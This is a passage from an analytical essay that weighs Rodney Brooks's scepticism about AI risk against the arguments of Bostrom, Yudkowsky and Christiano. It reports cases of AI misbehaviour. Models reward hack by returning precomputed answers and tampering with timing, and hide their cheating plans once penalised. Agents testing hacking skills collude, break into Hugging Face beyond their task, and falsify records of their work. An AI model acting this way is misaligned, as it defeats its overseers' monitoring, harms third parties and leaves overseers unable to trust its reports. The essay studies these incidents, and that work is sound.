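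Brooks's other example was the horse. Horses act on their own, have desires and are far stronger than people, yet people have lived and worked with them for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that only a proof can make a powerful agent safe. People could learn to manage horses by experience because a bad horse might kill its rider but could not outwit a whole society. They could also fence horses in and breed from the calm ones. All this was possible because people were more intelligent than horses, an advantage they would not have over a superintelligence. In his magazine article, Russell compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it.

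### Models that cheat

Since 2025, researchers have been able to compare these arguments with how AI models actually behave. Developers train many models on tasks that a program scores automatically, and the models sometimes get a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This resembles Russell's case of *n* and *k* variables, because developers care about many things in software and the score depends on only a few of them.

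METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program faster. It found the correct answer the scoring system had already worked out, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing. METR did not think the models had misunderstood their instructions, because they showed signs of knowing that users didn't want this and disowned such tricks when asked about them.

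A model's answers to questions are imperfect evidence of what it took into account while working. Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They read the reasoning an OpenAI model wrote as it worked, and found it openly planning to get past the tests without solving the problem. This is close to what Brooks's reader had described, a system that apparently knows what people want and does something else. The finding counts heavily against any argument that understanding people is enough to make a machine respect their wishes.

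The cheating by o3 is weaker evidence about whether builders would keep a product that ignored what people wanted. OpenAI had already released o3 when METR described the cheating, so cheating on some tasks did not keep the model off the market. Brooks could reply that people went on using o3 because it usually did what they asked, and that OpenAI had good reason to reduce the cheating.

Neither OpenAI model was trying to subvert society, and both were far from being a machine with one fixed goal and the power to pursue it everywhere. The more serious problem for Brooks's argument is that builders can reject only the faults they detect. Baker and colleagues penalised their model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but had largely stopped writing down its plans.

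## Is there evidence of danger, and would there be warning?

If builders can correct only the faults they detect, a lot depends on whether a dangerous machine would show its faults in time. Brooks thinks it would. He also says that people who fear superintelligence have no evidence it could exist, and that they talk about it as if it were magic, so nobody can prove them wrong.

### Superintelligence as magic

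Brooks bases the charge on the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would have no idea how it worked, so he couldn't tell what its limits were. He might suppose that it would run forever without recharging, or could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people reason about AGI the same way. When he debates them, they tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and he replies that this is not an argument.

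Someone who doesn't understand a technology can underrate it as easily as overrate it. Brooks asks whether Newton would have guessed that the phone let him talk to people anywhere in the world, and Newton probably wouldn't have. Brooks half admits the risk of underrating technology when he quotes another of Clarke's laws, that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and says he should probably be wary of that one himself.

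The charge applies to anyone who claims a future machine would have unlimited power, but Bostrom's argument assumes much less. As Bensinger summarised it in his MIRI post, a program that improved its own planning could far outpace people long before it reached diminishing returns. This assumes that limits exist but are well above human ability. Computers already beat the best human players at chess and Go, which is some evidence about where those limits lie, though only for those games. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that human brains did not evolve to do biochemistry or nuclear engineering, yet people can learn both. That suggests evolution happened to produce a general ability to reason, which engineers might also produce, but it doesn't show how far they could improve on it.

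Brooks made the charge against Sam Harris in particular. Brooks says Harris told him that their argument before the 2016 TED talk had led Harris to moderate his positions somewhat. Brooks's essay cites two errors from the talk, magic and the Hollywood plot. He considered writing a detailed review, but that would have required watching the talk a few more times.

In his talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris argued from three premises: that intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems, that people will go on improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. Brooks can dispute any of these, and in 2025 he doubted that the brain works by computation, so Harris's case is open to refutation. The charge fits Harris's estimate of speed better. He said electronic circuits run about a million times faster than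 biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer than the researchers who built it would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, but the speed of thought also depends on how many steps the thinking takes, and faster thinking would not shorten a year-long experiment.

Scott Alexander complained about the word "magic" in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), though he was not answering Brooks. He recalled sceptics who had said AI would matter only if someone could magically get billions of dollars' worth of computing power and magically scale AI up a thousand times. Companies then did both by ordinary means. The objection has persisted. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in October 2026, in Arthur Cerf's interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* for the French newspaper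 *Libération*.

### Global warming and the burden of proof

A commenter under the 2017 essay told Brooks that people could use similar arguments to dismiss global warming, since the climate had never changed rapidly in human history. The commenter added that political leaders like to hear that change will be small, so Brooks bore "a huge responsibility". Brooks answered that there had long been data on global warming, but there was "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. He said that if people took every imaginable disaster seriously, fear would stop them from doing anything.

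The two were partly discussing different subjects. The commenter was worried about machines taking jobs from cashiers and cleaners, and had not mentioned superintelligence.

On superintelligence, Brooks's contrast with climate science was fair in 2017. Climate scientists had a long record of measurements and a physical explanation for them, while AI-risk writers had an argument about goals and few observations. AI-risk writers had also made comparisons to climate change, but these didn't supply the data Brooks asked for. In his MIRI reply to the Edge contributors, Muehlhauser noted that thousands of people were already working on climate change. Bensinger thought that dismissing AGI because today's AI is narrow was like answering a worry about the climate with "But it's snowing outside!"

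But "no evidence at all" is too strong, even on Brooks's own view. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, and he told another reader that people are machines made of biomolecules. If engineers could build a machine as clever as a person, they could presumably copy it and run the copies on faster hardware. A thousand copies working together would outdo any one person at many intellectual tasks.

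Brooks puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a danger. One LessWrong reader defended a similar view by pointing out that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions, because nobody has ever seen an alien spaceship. AI-risk writers put the burden on whoever says it is safe to carry on, and a commenter on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog asked whether disregarding a possible danger wasn't the bigger gamble. Taken to an extreme, the first rule would stop people from preparing for any disaster that had not happened before, and the second would require them to guard against alien invasions as well. How much evidence to ask for depends on how demanding the precaution is, and in 2017 most AI-risk writers were asking for research.

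### Moore's law and the intelligence explosion

Brooks thinks many people suffer from "exponentialism", and that it does the most damage to predictions of the Singularity. He mentions followers of a "Singularity prophet" who expect it in 2029. The prophet is almost certainly the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thinks technology improves along a curve like Moore's law. Kurzweil actually expects the Singularity in the mid-2040s, and 2029 is when he expects a machine to pass for human in conversation.

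Muehlhauser had rejected this description of his side in a 2014 reply to Lee Smolin, who thought the case for worry was just a prediction based on Moore's law. Muehlhauser said that neither MIRI nor Bostrom argued that way. Some kinds of computer hardware and software had improved exponentially, he said, and others had not. Some parts of AI had advanced rapidly in recent years, but most had no good measure of progress to extrapolate from. Bensinger, who answered Brooks by name, called it "entirely correct" that more computing power would not magically produce intelligence, but said that Bostrom was no follower of Kurzweil.

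In 2017 Brooks applied the criticism more carefully than Smolin had, leaving out misaligned goals. It fits some AI-risk writers better now than it did then. The forecast behind *AI 2027* relies partly on METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months. Anyone who extends that trend has to explain, as Brooks asked, why it should continue.

An intelligence explosion depends on feedback, so it could happen even if Moore's law stopped. Suppose that AI does all the work of AI research, so that each doubling of its ability also doubles the speed of the research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. The pace after that depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

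| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | Total months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 97.5 |

An explosion happens only if each doubling of ability takes less than twice as much work as the last. If it takes exactly twice as much, ability grows at a steady exponential rate, and if it takes more, growth slows down.

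So the end of Moore's law does not refute Bostrom, but Brooks's broader point that no law governs progress in AI also applies to Bostrom. Nobody in 2017 knew which row of the table was closest to the truth. The research might also need new chips or long experiments, in which case doubling ability would not double the speed of the research.

### Annoying machines first

Brooks's example of a Hollywood scenario is *Blade Runner*, in which a detective calls an almost human robot from a coin-operated pay phone. Brooks expects people to have plenty of practice with lesser machines before any evil superintelligence appears. He says merely annoying machines will come first, then "the really grumpy machines", then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the superintelligence. He expects people to change both the machines and their surroundings as they go. Schneier and Nathan Sanders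 repeated the claim in a *New York Times* essay, republished as *AI Risks* (2023), citing Brooks for the view that people will see existential risks coming and have time to change course.

This is a forecast, so here the burden of proof falls on Brooks. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark, when discussing magic, that the properties of AGI are "completely unknown". If they are, nobody can know that it will arrive by small steps. History does support him, since most technologies first appear in weak and unreliable versions. For example, the American military nearly cancelled GPS several times before it worked as well as its planners had hoped.

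Brooks also argues that new technology is deployed slowly. In 2017 he was still finding factory computers that ran Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and the launch system for America's land-based nuclear missiles used eight-inch floppy disks. Old equipment would obstruct an AI trying to take over factories, but would do little to stop one that worked through software already online.

Brooks described a series of increasingly bad-tempered machines when he was discussing malevolent AI, and the series suits that case. But a machine with misaligned goals might not be bad-tempered. Its weaker predecessors might be pleasant and useful, and people would then give them more to do.

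Bostrom disagrees about the pace. He thinks superintelligence is likely to follow soon after the first AGI, which AI-risk writers call a fast takeoff. In the first row of the table, the fourth doubling comes six weeks after the third. At that pace, the warnings could arrive in the order Brooks expects but too close together for anyone to use. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher whose arguments against regulating AI research Brooks had praised in 2017, proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that AGI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that canaries help only if there is ample time between their collapse and AGI.

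A commenter on Schneier's blog argued in 2023 that events had already refuted the prediction of a fast takeoff, because AI had surpassed the abilities that were supposed to trigger one and several developers were advancing slowly side by side. This supports Brooks somewhat, but Bostrom expects the acceleration to start once AI does most of the work of improving AI, which it was not doing in 2023.

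Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, thinks that progress can be gradual and still end badly. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he rejected the Hollywood stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, as Brooks does. He feared that people would hand more and more decisions to systems trained on things that are easy to measure. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime and end up with fewer reports but just as much crime. Each step would look like an improvement by the measures people were watching, and by the time they saw the harm, they might depend on the systems too much to withdraw them. Brooks assumes that people will make good use of the time they have, whereas in Christiano's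 scenario they have years and still don't act.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why people might fail to act on a danger. He published it a few weeks after Brooks's essay, but was answering anyone who proposed to wait for a signal, not Brooks in particular. Yudkowsky described a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's explanation was that people don't want to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He thought there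 would be no equivalent signal for AGI.

He added that even experts often think an invention is decades away when it is nearly ready. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before they achieved it. A reader in a MetaFilter thread on the essay (2017) objected that AI has had the opposite problem, since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Brooks would agree, and both patterns are real. But experts' false alarms about AI could make people less likely to take a true one seriously.

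Yudkowsky and Brooks could both be right. Lesser failures may well come first, as Brooks says, and people may fail to act on them, like the students who saw the smoke and did not report it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, is the fullest outside account. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

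The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". The details of their findings are therefore less certain than the outline.

The break-in supports Brooks in one respect, because a lesser failure did come before any catastrophe. But the agents were working hard at a test, not being grumpy or belligerent, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. That behaviour is much closer to misaligned goals than to malevolence. Slow deployment didn't protect anyone either, because the agents needed only software and a few days.

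People were also slow to notice. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running during the tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI missed the attack as it happened. Hugging Face's own staff and AI tools detected the break-in, and the writer Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* (2026), thought OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose its part because Hugging Face went public. Earlier incidents in training, which METR's inquiry did not cover, were also warnings, but they did not lead OpenAI to switch on the monitors for these tests.

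After the break-in became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training and might have to "pace the rate of AI development". More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible. Alexander, who reported both responses, called the letter a major landmark, but the president of MIRI thought it was too little, too late. Axios reported that Altman was in Washington the same week, pressing for a speedy release of OpenAI's latest model.

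People also disagreed about what the warning meant. Axios presented it as a warning about cybersecurity, and a government that took it that way might strengthen hospital networks and leave AI training alone. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed OpenAI for restricting the agents badly and commentators for panicking. He is right about the restrictions, but AI-risk writers have always expected trouble from capable systems that people failed to control. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* (2026) that people "aren't wrong to be concerned".

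Alexander took Tyler Cowen to be arguing that the incident was reassuring because it had done little harm. He compared this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison works only if the danger from AI grows, as cancer is known to. That depends on whether agents become more capable faster than people learn to control them, which one incident can't settle.

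Brooks seems not to have commented on the break-in. Neither his late-July review of his old predictions nor his August post on the four time scales mentions it. The August post does give AI agents as an example of hype. Brooks says San Francisco's buses had no advertisements for them in mid-2025, and that a year later it was hard to find a bus with any other kind of AI advertisement.

Alexander now agrees with part of Brooks's view. He thinks most people won't accept an obvious problem until it happens, but they do pay attention once it starts, which should give them a few extra chances. He doesn't expect this to work with a real superintelligence, which would understand that a visible failure puts people on their guard and would try to avoid one. The agents in July had already looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about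 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scoring system, but investigators rely on the same records to find out what went wrong.
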